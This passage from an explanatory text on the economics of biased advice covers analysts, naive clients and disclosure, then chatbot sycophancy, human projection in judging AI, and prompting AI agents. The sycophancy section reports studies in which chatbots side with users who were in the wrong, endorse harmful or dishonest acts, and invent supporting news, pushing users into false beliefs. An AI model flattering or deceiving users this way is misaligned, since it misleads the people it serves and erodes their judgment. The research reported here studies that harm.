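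Her decisions average 0.5, the same as the state, so his bias does not push them up. It costs her information instead. Her average loss is 0.031, compared with 0.009 if she let him decide under the best cap. With a bias above 0.25, he can tell her nothing she would believe. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected the original proof that equilibria of this kind exist, but confirmed the result.)

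### Clients who take advice at face value

Naive clients take the message as the truth. An adviser with a bias of 0.1 who faces only naive clients reports s + 0.1, capped at 1. They do as he says and lose 0.009 on average, less than a third of what a client who knows his bias loses. Because they believe him, he can give them precise information, and the distortion hurts them less than vagueness would.

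Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, state as a general result that clients do better if all of them are naive than if none are. In this example, that result holds only for biases up to about 0.33. Above that level, clients who fully trust the adviser do worse than if they decided alone, as with delegation.

Most advisers have both naive and wary clients. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study an adviser who cares about the average response of such a group. The wary clients know how he exaggerates and correct for it. Suppose a share is worth 20, an analyst wants investors to value it at 21 on average, and a quarter of them are naive. He says it is worth 24. The naive quarter believe him, the others work out that it is worth 20, and the average valuation is 21.

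The adviser has no reason to say anything else. If he said 25, wary investors would infer 21 and naive ones would believe 25, so the average belief would be 22, more than he wants. In general, he adds b/α, where α is the share of naive clients. The table shows the results when b is 1 and each client's loss is the square of her error.

| Share of naive clients | What the analyst adds | Loss of a naive client | Average loss of all clients |
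|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| A quarter | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| A tenth | 10 | 100 | 10 |

In every row, the analyst gets exactly the average response he wants, but the fewer naive clients there are, the more he has to mislead each of them to get it. Their losses grow so fast that the average loss across all clients rises too, even though fewer clients bear a loss.

If the adviser has one client and does not know whether she is naive, he exaggerates by the same amount but no longer gets what he wants. When there is a one-in-four chance that she is naive, his average loss is 3, because a wary client does nothing extra and a naive one goes 3 further than he would like. He would rather exaggerate less, but a wary client would then undervalue the share.

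These results assume that the adviser can always name a higher number. Ottaviani and Squintani study the case where there is a highest possible message. The adviser then exaggerates by b/α until he gets close to that maximum, and beyond that point he sends messages at or near it. The next table again uses states between 0 and 1 and a bias of 0.1, for a client who may or may not be naive.

| Chance that the client is naive | What the adviser reports | Her loss if naive | Her loss if wary |
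|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | s + 0.1 up to s = 0.90, then 1 | 0.009 | – |
| 75% | s + 0.13 up to s = 0.83, then 1 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |
| 50% | s + 0.2 up to s = 0.76, then 1 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| 0% | "below 0.3" or "above 0.3" | – | 0.031 |

Wary clients benefit from naive ones because an adviser who knows that some clients will take him literally has to limit his exaggeration. His reports therefore stay precise enough for wary clients to decode. Teaching some clients to be wary helps them but leaves everyone else worse off, including clients who were already wary.

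For this reason, Ottaviani and Squintani prefer reducing the adviser's bias to educating his clients. If the bias in the third row fell to 0.05, a naive client's loss would fall from 0.035 to 0.009, and a wary client's would fall too. Kartik and colleagues use a similar argument to defend the "Chinese walls" that separate a bank's research from its investment banking. If all clients were wary, the bank would want such a wall itself, since its bias would only make its advice less credible. But it can profit from the bias when clients are naive, so it may build the wall only if the law requires it.

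Laboratory results are broadly consistent with the model. Ottaviani and Squintani cite a study by Cai and Wang in which advisers with a large bias sent the highest possible message 57 percent of the time. Clients still learned more from the messages than they would have if everyone had been fully strategic.

Neither model explains why some clients are naive, though projection, as Madarász shows, is one possible source.

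### Small investors and stock analysts

Stock analysts have several reasons to be too positive. Positive reports bring in more trading commissions, because anyone can act on advice to buy, while advice to sell is mostly useful to people who already own the share. Companies may also stop talking to analysts who criticise them. The pressure is greater on affiliated analysts, whose employers also earn fees for helping the companies they cover issue shares or bonds.

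Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, examined whether investors allow for analysts' incentives. They used trades on the New York Stock Exchange, attributing large trades to institutions and small ones to individuals. Their 2004 working paper, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, which covers trades from 1993 to 2002, reports that only 4.5 percent of recommendations were negative. An investor who understood the analysts' incentives would therefore read "hold" as a mild warning. The table shows how the two groups reacted to recommendations.

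| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | bought, but only if the analyst was unaffiliated | bought |
| Buy | no unusual trading | bought |
| Hold | sold | no unusual trading |

Large traders shifted every recommendation down a step, while small traders followed them literally and did not distinguish between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. A portfolio that followed the recommendations literally lost money relative to the market, and affiliated analysts' advice did worse than unaffiliated analysts' advice over every period from three months to five years.

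Malmendier and Shanthikumar argue that even if small investors did not know which analysts were affiliated, this cannot fully explain how they traded. An investor who could not tell the analysts apart should still have discounted all recommendations by the average bias, and so should have sold on "hold". She could also have relied on analysts whose firms never do investment banking, who are easy to identify and were the least biased. But small investors did not show unusual trading in response to these analysts' advice. Competition did not correct the bias, since affiliated analysts distorted their recommendations more when more analysts covered the same share.

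A positive recommendation may also be an honest mistake, because analysts tend to cover companies they like. The client would then be wrong about the analyst's judgement rather than his motives. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, separate the two explanations by comparing each analyst's recommendations with the earnings forecasts he issued at the same time. An analyst who is honestly too optimistic should be too optimistic in both, whereas one who wants to attract small investors has a reason to inflate his recommendations more than his forecasts, because small investors follow the recommendations.

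### When disclosure makes the advice worse

Regulators often require advisers to disclose their conflicts of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found in an experiment that disclosure can backfire. Clients guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could take a closer look sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the client's guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

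The jars held about \$18 on average. Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about \$16. Those with an incentive to push guesses up suggested about \$20 if the client did not know about the incentive, and about \$24 if she did. Clients who knew discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They guessed about \$18 on average, compared with about \$17 for clients who did not know. Although their average was close to the true one, their individual guesses were further off than those of the uninformed clients, and they earned less.

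Kartik and colleagues' model also predicts that an adviser will exaggerate more when he expects more of his clients to be wary. In the model, clients who know about the bias correct for it perfectly, but clients in the experiment knew only its direction and had no way to find out its size. Cain and his colleagues also suspected that disclosure eased the advisers' consciences because clients had been warned.

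### Chatbots that agree with the user

Chatbots often agree with users or flatter them more than the facts justify, partly because developers train them on users' ratings. This tendency is known as sycophancy. A sycophantic chatbot favours whatever the user already thinks, so its bias varies from user to user, whereas an analyst's bias is the same for every client.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, approved of what users had done. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful or dishonest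 actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

Two theoretical papers from February 2026 explain how such a chatbot could mislead a user who reasons perfectly from her beliefs about it. In both, her only mistake is to assume that its answers do not depend on her opinion.

### A user who counts agreement as evidence

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a long conversation about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vaccine is safe. In the model it is safe, but the user starts with even odds. Each round has four steps:

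- The user states an opinion, which she draws at random from her current belief. If she is 70 percent sure that the vaccine is safe, she says so 70 percent of the time.
- The chatbot looks at two pieces of news, each of which points to the truth with probability 0.6.
- It reports one piece of news. An impartial answer picks one of the two at random, while a sycophantic answer gives whatever best supports the user's opinion, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
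- The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, as if the answer were impartial.

Each answer changes her odds by a factor of 1.5. After hearing twelve more reports of danger than of safety, she is 99 percent sure that the vaccine is dangerous.

If a few early reports happen to point to danger, she voices doubts more often, the chatbot supports them, and her doubts grow, even though its answers are not aimed at convincing her of anything. Suppose a third of its answers are sycophantic and she is already almost certain of the danger. She hears about danger 60 percent of the time, which is exactly what she would expect if the vaccine were dangerous. Like the principal who mistook her agent's bias for a fact about her branches, she could not detect her mistake by comparing her data with her expectations.

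Her false belief can sustain itself once more than a sixth of the chatbot's answers are sycophantic, because what she hears then fits danger better than safety. The threshold rises to five twelfths if the chatbot may report only true items. It then needs a real piece of bad news, which it has 64 percent of the time, when at least one of its two items points to danger. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put the share of sycophantic answers at 50 to 70 percent for a range of leading models in 2025, though they treat this only as a rough guide.

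The table shows the chance, calculated from the model, that this user ever becomes 99 percent sure of the danger if she can continue the conversation for as long as she likes.

| The chatbot's answers | Chance of near-certainty in the false belief |
|---|---|
| Always impartial | 0.8% |
| Half sycophantic, true items only | 6% |
| Half sycophantic, inventions allowed | 31% |

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot could invent news and every answer was sycophantic, half the simulated users became almost certain of the danger. Even when only a tenth of answers were sycophantic, users became almost certain significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, whether or not the sycophantic chatbot could invent news.

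They also simulated a chatbot that invented news at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but fewer at every level. Much of the harm therefore comes from the feedback loop between what the user says and what she hears. Stopping a chatbot from inventing facts would weaken that loop but not eliminate it.

### Examples that fit the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, study a user who asks a chatbot for examples to help her discover a rule. She tells it her current guess, and it gives her examples that fit the guess. She assumes they are a fair sample of what the rule produces.

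Suppose a user has seen the sequence 2-4-6 and thinks two rules are equally likely: "even numbers", which is correct, and "even numbers that go up by two". Assume that a tenth of all even sequences also go up by two. If she guesses the narrow rule, the chatbot gives an example that fits it, such as 8-10-12. She thinks this example is ten times as likely under the narrow rule, so she becomes 91 percent sure of that rule, and 99 percent sure after a second such example. If she guesses the broad rule, the chatbot draws its example from all even sequences, and nine times out of ten it rules out the narrow rule.

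Averaged over both guesses, her belief in the narrow rule after the first example is still 50 percent. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general. A large group of such users would get no closer to the truth on average, even as each user became increasingly certain. With a fair sample, each user would eventually settle on the rule that fits the world best, as in Berk's theorem.

An experiment tested this with 557 people and a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each participant saw 2-4-6 and then two more sequences from the chatbot. After every sequence, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The rule was that all three numbers were even. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions.

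| What the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever it chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth version, the researchers told the chatbot to praise participants' thinking but let it choose the numbers, and 11.8 percent of participants found the rule.

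The chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. The random numbers helped five times as many people find the rule and made the others far less sure of their wrong guesses. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and 16 percent of the people who saw random numbers never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of those who saw confirming ones. The difference between confirming and contradicting examples in how many people found the rule could also be due to chance.

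Two new sequences show how the process starts but are too few to show where it ends. Participants also had no strong feelings about the numbers. People who ask about politics or their own lives may hold firmer beliefs, which could make them harder to mislead or more eager for agreement.

### How users judge an agreeable assistant

In both models, the user thinks the chatbot is impartial. Cheng and colleagues found signs of this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

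Participants who talked to the approving chatbot felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher, trusted it somewhat more, and were 13 percent more willing to use it again for similar questions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also report, in a preprint of the same title, that participants called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one.

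In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. They then wrote to the other person. Half of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read a critical one.

Because the researchers compared approval with disapproval, the ratings do not show how much people like flattery. Some participants may just have disliked the criticism. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral version, but found that people often interpreted neutral answers as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a neutral chatbot that presents several points of view without taking sides. Two of its five studies also include a chatbot that challenges the user. These comparisons make it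 easier to separate the effect of agreement from that of criticism.

Users' preferences also make their mistake harder to correct through experience. A client who follows a biased analyst eventually sees what happens to the share price, but someone who asks a chatbot whether she treated a friend badly may never get an independent answer. If the chatbot's approval makes her less likely to talk to the friend, she is also less likely to hear from the person who could best tell her.

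### Whether a warning helps

Chandra and colleagues also model a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She knows exactly how it chooses its answers, but not what share of them are sycophantic. At first she considers every share from none to all equally likely, and she learns about the share and the vaccine at the same time.

Suppose the user knows that half of the chatbot's answers are sycophantic. If she says that the vaccine is dangerous and the chatbot agrees, the odds of danger should rise by a factor of only 1.14 instead of 1.5, because it would probably have agreed anyway. Twelve agreeing answers would make her 83 percent sure, while the naive user would be 99 percent sure. If the chatbot contradicts her, she should give its answer full weight, because a sycophantic answer would never contradict her.

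In the simulations, the warned user was much less likely than the naive one to become almost certain of the danger. If nearly all the answers were sycophantic, she soon noticed, stopped relying on them, and stayed unsure about the vaccine. Moderate sycophancy was harder to notice, and when up to half of the answers were sycophantic, she still reached the wrong conclusion more often than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that reported only true items was more dangerous to her than one that also invented some, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

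Chandra and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly rational and well-informed user is vulnerable, which is true, but the risk to her is small. A Bayesian whose model contains the truth, and who starts with even odds, has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99 percent sure of the wrong answer. For the warned user, this limit applies to her average risk across all levels of sycophancy, so her risk can be higher at some levels. The naive user's 31 percent is possible only because her model leaves out sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a very small risk matters when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

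Real users know less than the warned user in the model, and a warning may not change how they react. Chandra and colleagues describe two men who had long conversations with a chatbot. One came to believe that he was living in a false universe, and the other that he had made a major mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering them, but they went on believing it. In several user studies the paper reviews, some people who noticed the flattery became more sceptical, while others thought it was justified or even welcome.

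Merely labelling advice as AI-written does not seem to help. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 801 people read the same replies, but the researchers told some of them that the author was a person and others that it was an AI. People trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their view of the conflict just as much. The adviser's approval had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective, so a warning about sycophancy might do more than a label, though the experiments did not test one.

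The user in Chandra and colleagues' model always states her opinion first. If she asked a neutral question instead, the chatbot would have no opinion to agree with, which might protect her better than a warning. A neutral question would not protect her from a chatbot whose owner earns a commission on the products it recommends, because that bias, like the analyst's, would not depend on what she said. To allow for it, she would have to know who was paying the commission.

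## Users who judge AI by what is hard for people

Even an impartial chatbot can mislead a user who is wrong about what it can do. If a colleague gets a simple sum wrong, people doubt the rest of his work, and if he solves a hard problem, they trust him with easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge AI the same way, although a task that is hard for people may be easy for AI, and vice versa. They call this tendency to assume that AI struggles with whatever people struggle with human projection. It differs from the projection between people that Madarász studied, in which a principal assumes that others know what she knows.

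### One ability, one scale of difficulty

In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, the user thinks that every agent has a single level of ability and every task a single level of difficulty. She knows how hard a task is for people, but she takes its difficulty for the AI to be

λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

where λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1.

Suppose she thinks an AI is equally likely to be able or weak. If she projects fully, she expects an able AI to solve 98 percent of easy tasks and 60 percent of hard ones, and a weak AI to solve 80 and 20 percent. In fact human difficulty makes no difference, and an able AI solves 85 percent of all tasks and a weak one 55 percent. The table shows how likely she should think it is that the AI is able after seeing it attempt one task, and how likely she does think it is. (The numbers are invented.)

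| What she sees | Her estimate if she projects | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on an easy task | 9% | 25% |
| Failure on a hard task | 33% | 25% |
| Success on an easy task | 55% | 61% |
| Success on a hard task | 75% | 61% |

She reads too much into easy failures and hard successes, and too little into the other two results.

Earlier evidence suggests that people think of an AI as having one general ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

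Dreyfuss and Raux leave open whether projection is irrational. Most users know very little about how an AI works, and a single scale of difficulty lets them learn something about every task from a few observations. Someone who judged each kind of task separately would avoid the error but would need much more experience to use the AI well.

### Predicting ChatGPT's results in mathematics

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools. They gave each problem to about 40 adults and measured its difficulty as the share who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It solved 82 percent of them, while the adults solved about two thirds. But it failed about as often on problems that nearly everyone could solve as on those that most people got wrong.

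In December 2023, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each of ten problems, and another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. They earned a small bonus for accuracy. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80 percent, which was almost exactly right, but people expected it to solve about 90 percent of the easiest problems and only 65 percent of the hardest. Their estimates explained 0.2 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's results, while estimates about people explained 39 percent of the variation in theirs.

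For every 10-point increase in human difficulty, participants' estimates fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.6 points for a person. People may only partly project human difficulty onto ChatGPT, or they may think it is so good at mathematics that difficulty matters less to it. The tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people provide some support for the second explanation, because their estimates for a person fell by only 3.5 points.

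Participants then estimated the agent's chance of success on one more problem, which was always hard. After learning how the same agent had done on a different problem, they gave a new estimate. In the researchers' regressions, a success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations of ChatGPT by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. When people judged a person, the differences were about 16 points for successes and 11 points for failures.

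Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also generalise directly between similar problems. Success on a hard problem would then raise expectations for another hard problem both because it suggests high ability and because the problems are similar. Failure on an easy problem would be less informative about a hard one because the two are less alike. This would explain why difficulty mattered less after a failure.

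### Why she uses the AI for everything or nothing

A user who projects may never find the right use for an AI, even if she sees the outcome of every task she gives it. Suppose she has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and knows that people succeed at 78 percent of the easy ones and 23 percent of the hard ones. The AI succeeds at 66 percent of each kind, so she should use it only for the hard tasks, which would give her an overall success rate of 72 percent.

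To work out what she will do instead, we need to know how she thinks success depends on ability and difficulty. A common formula in educational testing is

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ability − difficulty

where p is the chance of success. If we set people's ability at 0, the difficulty is −1.27 for the easy tasks and 1.21 for the hard ones. The table shows what she concludes about the AI if she projects fully and has plenty of data.

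| Tasks she gives the AI | Ability she infers | Success she expects on easy tasks | Success she expects on hard tasks | What she does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | −0.60 | 66% | 14% | stops using it |
| Hard only | 1.87 | 96% | 66% | gives it the easy tasks too |
| Both | 0.90 | 90% | 42% | continues |

If the user tries the AI on easy tasks first, she finds that it does worse than people and concludes that it must be worse at hard tasks too. She stops using it, so she never learns that she is wrong. Her success rate is then 50.5 percent.

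If the user starts with the hard tasks, she is impressed and gives the AI the easy ones as well. It does much worse on those than she expected, which lowers her opinion of it, but she still thinks it is better than people at everything. Her success rate is now 66 percent. The same user can therefore end up using the same AI too little or too much, depending on which tasks she starts with.

Both outcomes are Berk–Nash equilibria, the concept that Dreyfuss and Raux use. They prove that for a user who projects fully, using the AI for neither task is always an equilibrium, and using it for only one never is. (They leave aside the case where the AI's ability seems exactly equal to people's.) Using it for both is an equilibrium if its success rates are high enough relative to people's, which under the formula above means that its average success rate must be higher than people's average.

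If the AI solved only 40 percent of the easy tasks and 40 percent of the hard ones, it would still be better than people at the hard ones. A user who began with the hard tasks would go on to use it for the easy ones, see it fail at most of them, and give up on it altogether.

Dreyfuss and Raux also consider what happens as an AI improves. Suppose that the AI in the example always solves the same share of easy and hard tasks. The user should give it the hard tasks once that share exceeds 23 percent, and the easy ones once it exceeds 78 percent. If she projects, she can't settle on using the AI at all until the share reaches 50.5 percent, and any lasting use after that is for both kinds of task. Projection therefore delays her use of the AI at first, and later leads her to give it easy tasks before it is good enough at them.

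A user who relies on the AI for everything could discover her mistake by counting its successes on easy and hard tasks separately. She would soon see that it does equally well on both. Her total number of successes would not be enough, because it matches what she expects: the AI does 24 points worse than she expects on easy tasks and 24 points better on hard ones.

### Sixty decisions with feedback

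In August 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux tested this prediction with the success rates used above. Participants saw 60 mathematics problems, half easy for people and half hard. For each, they chose a random person or the AI, learned whether their choice had solved it, and earned 3 cents if it had. They then decided who should do ten more problems of each kind, for higher stakes.

Half of the participants dealt with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo whose sample answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The others dealt with a nameless "black box". Dreyfuss and Raux assumed that people would project less onto the black box. The results below are for 117 participants.

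| | "Morgan" | "Black box" |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI for both kinds | 34% | 15% |
| Chose the AI for hard problems only | 55% | 73% |
| Estimate of its success on easy problems, before and after | 89%, 71% | 75%, 61% |
| Estimate of its success on hard problems, before and after | 79%, 70% | 63%, 65% |

The less human presentation reduced over-use by more than half. It also lowered people's initial expectations, which could itself have reduced over-use, but the reduction was about as large when the researchers controlled for those expectations.

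In the researchers' first attempt, with a sample of 309, the black box also reduced over-use, but it did not lead more people to the best choice. Many of those participants seem to have misjudged which problems were harder for people, so in the second attempt the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school".

The experiment supports the predicted effect of presentation better than it supports the equilibrium. In both groups, most people used the AI only for hard problems, which a user who projects fully would not keep doing. Dreyfuss and Raux allow for this by assuming that only some people project fully. By the end, the average participant also knew that the AI was about equally good at both kinds of problem, while a fully projecting user would have put its success at 90 percent on easy problems and 42 percent on hard ones.

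Some of the remaining over-use may have occurred simply because people saw little reason to prefer either Morgan or a person for easy problems. After 60 problems, those who had worked with Morgan thought, on average, that it solved 71 percent of the easy problems and that people solved 72 percent. A minority may have continued to project, which the averages would not show.

### Useless answers from a parenting chatbot

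Dreyfuss and Raux also studied a chatbot called Dewey on ParentData.org, a website for parents founded by the economist Emily Oster. At the time, Dewey compared a user's question with a list of prepared questions and gave the answer to the one that seemed most similar. People had checked these answers, so they were generally good, but Dewey sometimes picked one that answered a different question.

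Some of these mistakes look more human than others. One parent asked for the best car seat and got advice on where in the car to install it. Another asked the same question and got a comparison of baby food brands. Neither answer helps, but a person might conceivably make the first mistake. The researchers found five such pairs of real conversations, in which other parents had rated the two answers about equally useless but one misunderstanding more reasonable.

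They then showed 905 people, who were parents, expecting a child or trying to conceive, three good answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw more reasonable mistakes and half saw less reasonable ones. Among those who saw the less reasonable mistakes, expectations of Dewey fell 80 percent further and trust fell 75 percent further than in the other group. At the end, everyone could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of articles. Forty-nine percent of those who had seen the more reasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 39 percent of the others. Within three weeks, 3.3 percent of the first group and 1.3 percent of the second had used it, or only about 15 and 6 people.

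In all five pairs, the more reasonable answer also had a slightly higher average rating for usefulness. These differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers controlled for them, but they may account for a little of the effect.

It is less clear whether the participants were wrong to react as they did. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a strange mistake is weak evidence of Dewey's quality, because Dewey measures similarity in its own way and most of its answers are very useful. But the participants had seen only five answers and didn't know how Dewey worked. A parent who gave up on it after reading an answer about baby food would have lost a good source of advice, but her caution was understandable.

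### Generalising from one answer

A user decides which tasks to give an AI next based on what she infers from one of its answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern of these inferences the human generalisation function. They collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from an AI's right or wrong answer, using 79 tasks from two standard sets of test questions. The inferences were consistent enough for a computer model to predict them. As Dreyfuss and Raux point out, people generalised only between some subjects, such as from mathematics to physics but not to literature. This suggests that users think of AI as having several related abilities rather than just one.

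Vafa and colleagues found that a more capable model can do worse on the tasks people choose to give it, especially when mistakes do a lot of harm. Suppose a weak model solves all of 50 easy tasks and none of 50 hard ones. Its users soon learn to give it only the easy ones, so it makes no mistakes. A stronger model solves 40 of the easy tasks and 45 of the hard ones. Users see it succeed on hard tasks, so they give it all 100, and it gets 15 wrong. If each success counts as one point and each mistake does ten times as much harm as a success does good, the weak model scores 50 and the stronger one scores −65. The stronger model is the better choice only if a mistake does less than about 2.3 times as much harm as a success does good.

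The models in that study, such as GPT-4, are now old. In a more recent experiment, *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) tested how people interpret an AI's record when the tasks do not differ visibly in difficulty. Their 810 participants saw 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and decided after each sequence whether to count on the next outcome being a success. Everyone saw the same sequences, but the researchers told some participants that the outcomes came from an AI predicting share prices, others that they came from a person doing so, and the rest that they came from rolls of dice.

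When a sequence contained mostly successes instead of mostly failures, the share of people who counted on another success rose by 61 percentage points if a person had produced the sequence, 56 if an AI had and 30 if dice had. The difference between the AI and the person was statistically significant in the researchers' regression but not in a simpler test. People therefore take an AI's record as a sign of ability almost as readily as a person's.

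Herold and colleagues also told participants how well they had done and let them choose between an AI and a person for a final round. Of those who had been judging an AI, 65 percent stayed with it after doing well and 47 percent after doing badly. Of those who had been judging a person, 25 percent and 12 percent, respectively, stayed with the person. Feedback had a similar effect in both groups, so there was no sign that people were quicker to abandon an AI.

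Two studies measured expectations about time and effort instead of success. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds per task on average. They expected it to speed up 18 of 24 tasks, but thought help from a highly intelligent person would speed up only 5. They overestimated the time AI would save them, as experienced software developers did in a 2025 trial. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks, such as naming a single Olympic medallist, and that they use it for such tasks more often than others predict.

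*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* found no significant difference between easier and harder tasks. This is evidence against projection as the explanation, since people who project expect too much of AI on easy tasks. People may instead overlook the time it takes to write a request and read the reply.

### Older models and newer users

The harm from projection depends on the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux also gave their mathematics problems to two other models of the time, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. GPT-4's success rate fell by about 1 point for every 10 points of human difficulty, barely distinguishable from no effect. Bard's fell by about 3 points, almost exactly the decline that participants had expected of ChatGPT. Someone who projected human difficulty onto Bard would have overestimated its overall success rate but correctly predicted how much that rate fell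 as problems got harder for people.

None of these measurements covers the models of 2026. GPT-4 solved nearly all of the easiest problems, and current models would probably solve nearly all of the hard ones. To find out whether current models fail more often on tasks that people find harder, researchers need tasks that these models still often get wrong. In early 2025, Dreyfuss and Raux cited two studies from 2023 and 2024 in which AI systems struggled with tasks that people found simple, but those systems are also out of date.

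Users have changed too. Only 24 percent of the people who judged ChatGPT in 2023 said they had ever interacted with AI. Someone who uses it every day has many more chances to notice where it fails, and may rely less on what is hard for people when judging it.

Developers could also make an AI's mistakes easier to predict. Raux, interviewed in *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), suggests giving more weight in training to the mistakes that most damage users' trust. If this led an AI to make fewer mistakes on easy tasks, people who judged it by human standards would make better decisions about when to use it. But if it only made the mistakes look more reasonable, they would trust the AI more without getting better answers.

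## Users who tell an AI agent what they want

A user who knows how capable an AI agent is can still misjudge how well it has understood her. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. It buys a non-refundable ticket with a very long layover. She would have refused such a ticket but did not think to rule it out. Her instructions leave out part of what she wants, although the agent has no aims of its own in this example.

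Instead of telling an AI agent what she wants, a user could show it what she has chosen in the past. In economics, stated preferences are what people say they want, and revealed preferences are what their choices imply they want. Ellis and Huang tested which works better as an instruction to an AI agent, and whether people can tell which works better for them.

### Thirteen choices and a prompt

In early 2026, 267 adults in the United States each made 13 choices between two lotteries. Two of the choices were easy, five were hard, and six tested for well-known departures from the standard theory of choice under risk. The subjects then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose between lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while they wrote, and had to spend at least a minute writing. They saw no sample prompts.

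Ellis and Huang gave the 13 choices to one agent and the prompt to another. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time. The subjects then answered 13 new questions of the same kinds, and the researchers counted how many answers each agent predicted correctly. The subjects did not know about this comparison, so they had no reason to make their answers match their prompts. They had a financial incentive to instruct the agents well, because their bonus came from one randomly drawn lottery that either they or one of the agents had chosen.

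| What the prediction was based on | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The subject's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the subject's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, using a standard economic model | 75% |

Predictions from the choices were about 3 percentage points more accurate than predictions from the prompt, a difference of less than half a question out of 13. But an agent that knew nothing about the subject already predicted 65 percent of the answers correctly, so the prompt added only 6 points and the choices 9. Two choices from the harder questions were enough to match the prompt. Easy questions reveal less about a person because almost everyone answers them the same way.

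No agent could have predicted every answer. Agranov and Ortoleva, whose 2017 experiment supplied some of the questions, found that most people sometimes change their answer when asked the same question again.

### Why the prompts fell short

A prompt can fail because words describe attitudes to risk poorly, or because the writer doesn't find the right words. To separate these explanations, Ellis and Huang had Claude write a prompt for each subject, using that subject's 13 choices and the same instructions. An agent that received only this text did about as well as the one that had the choices themselves. A written prompt can therefore convey a person's attitude to risk, but most subjects didn't write one that did.

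Claude's prompts averaged about 1,500 characters, and the subjects' averaged about 240. The subjects used "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude, while Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as the subjects. The closer a subject's prompt was in meaning to Claude's, the less the two agents tended to differ, but this similarity explained only about 1 percent of the variation.

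A subject may also have described her preferences clearly but wrongly. If she says she avoids risk but then takes risky lotteries, her prompt will mislead the agent however well she writes. Claude had only her choices to describe, not her beliefs about herself. The experiment does not separate this kind of error from difficulty putting preferences into words.

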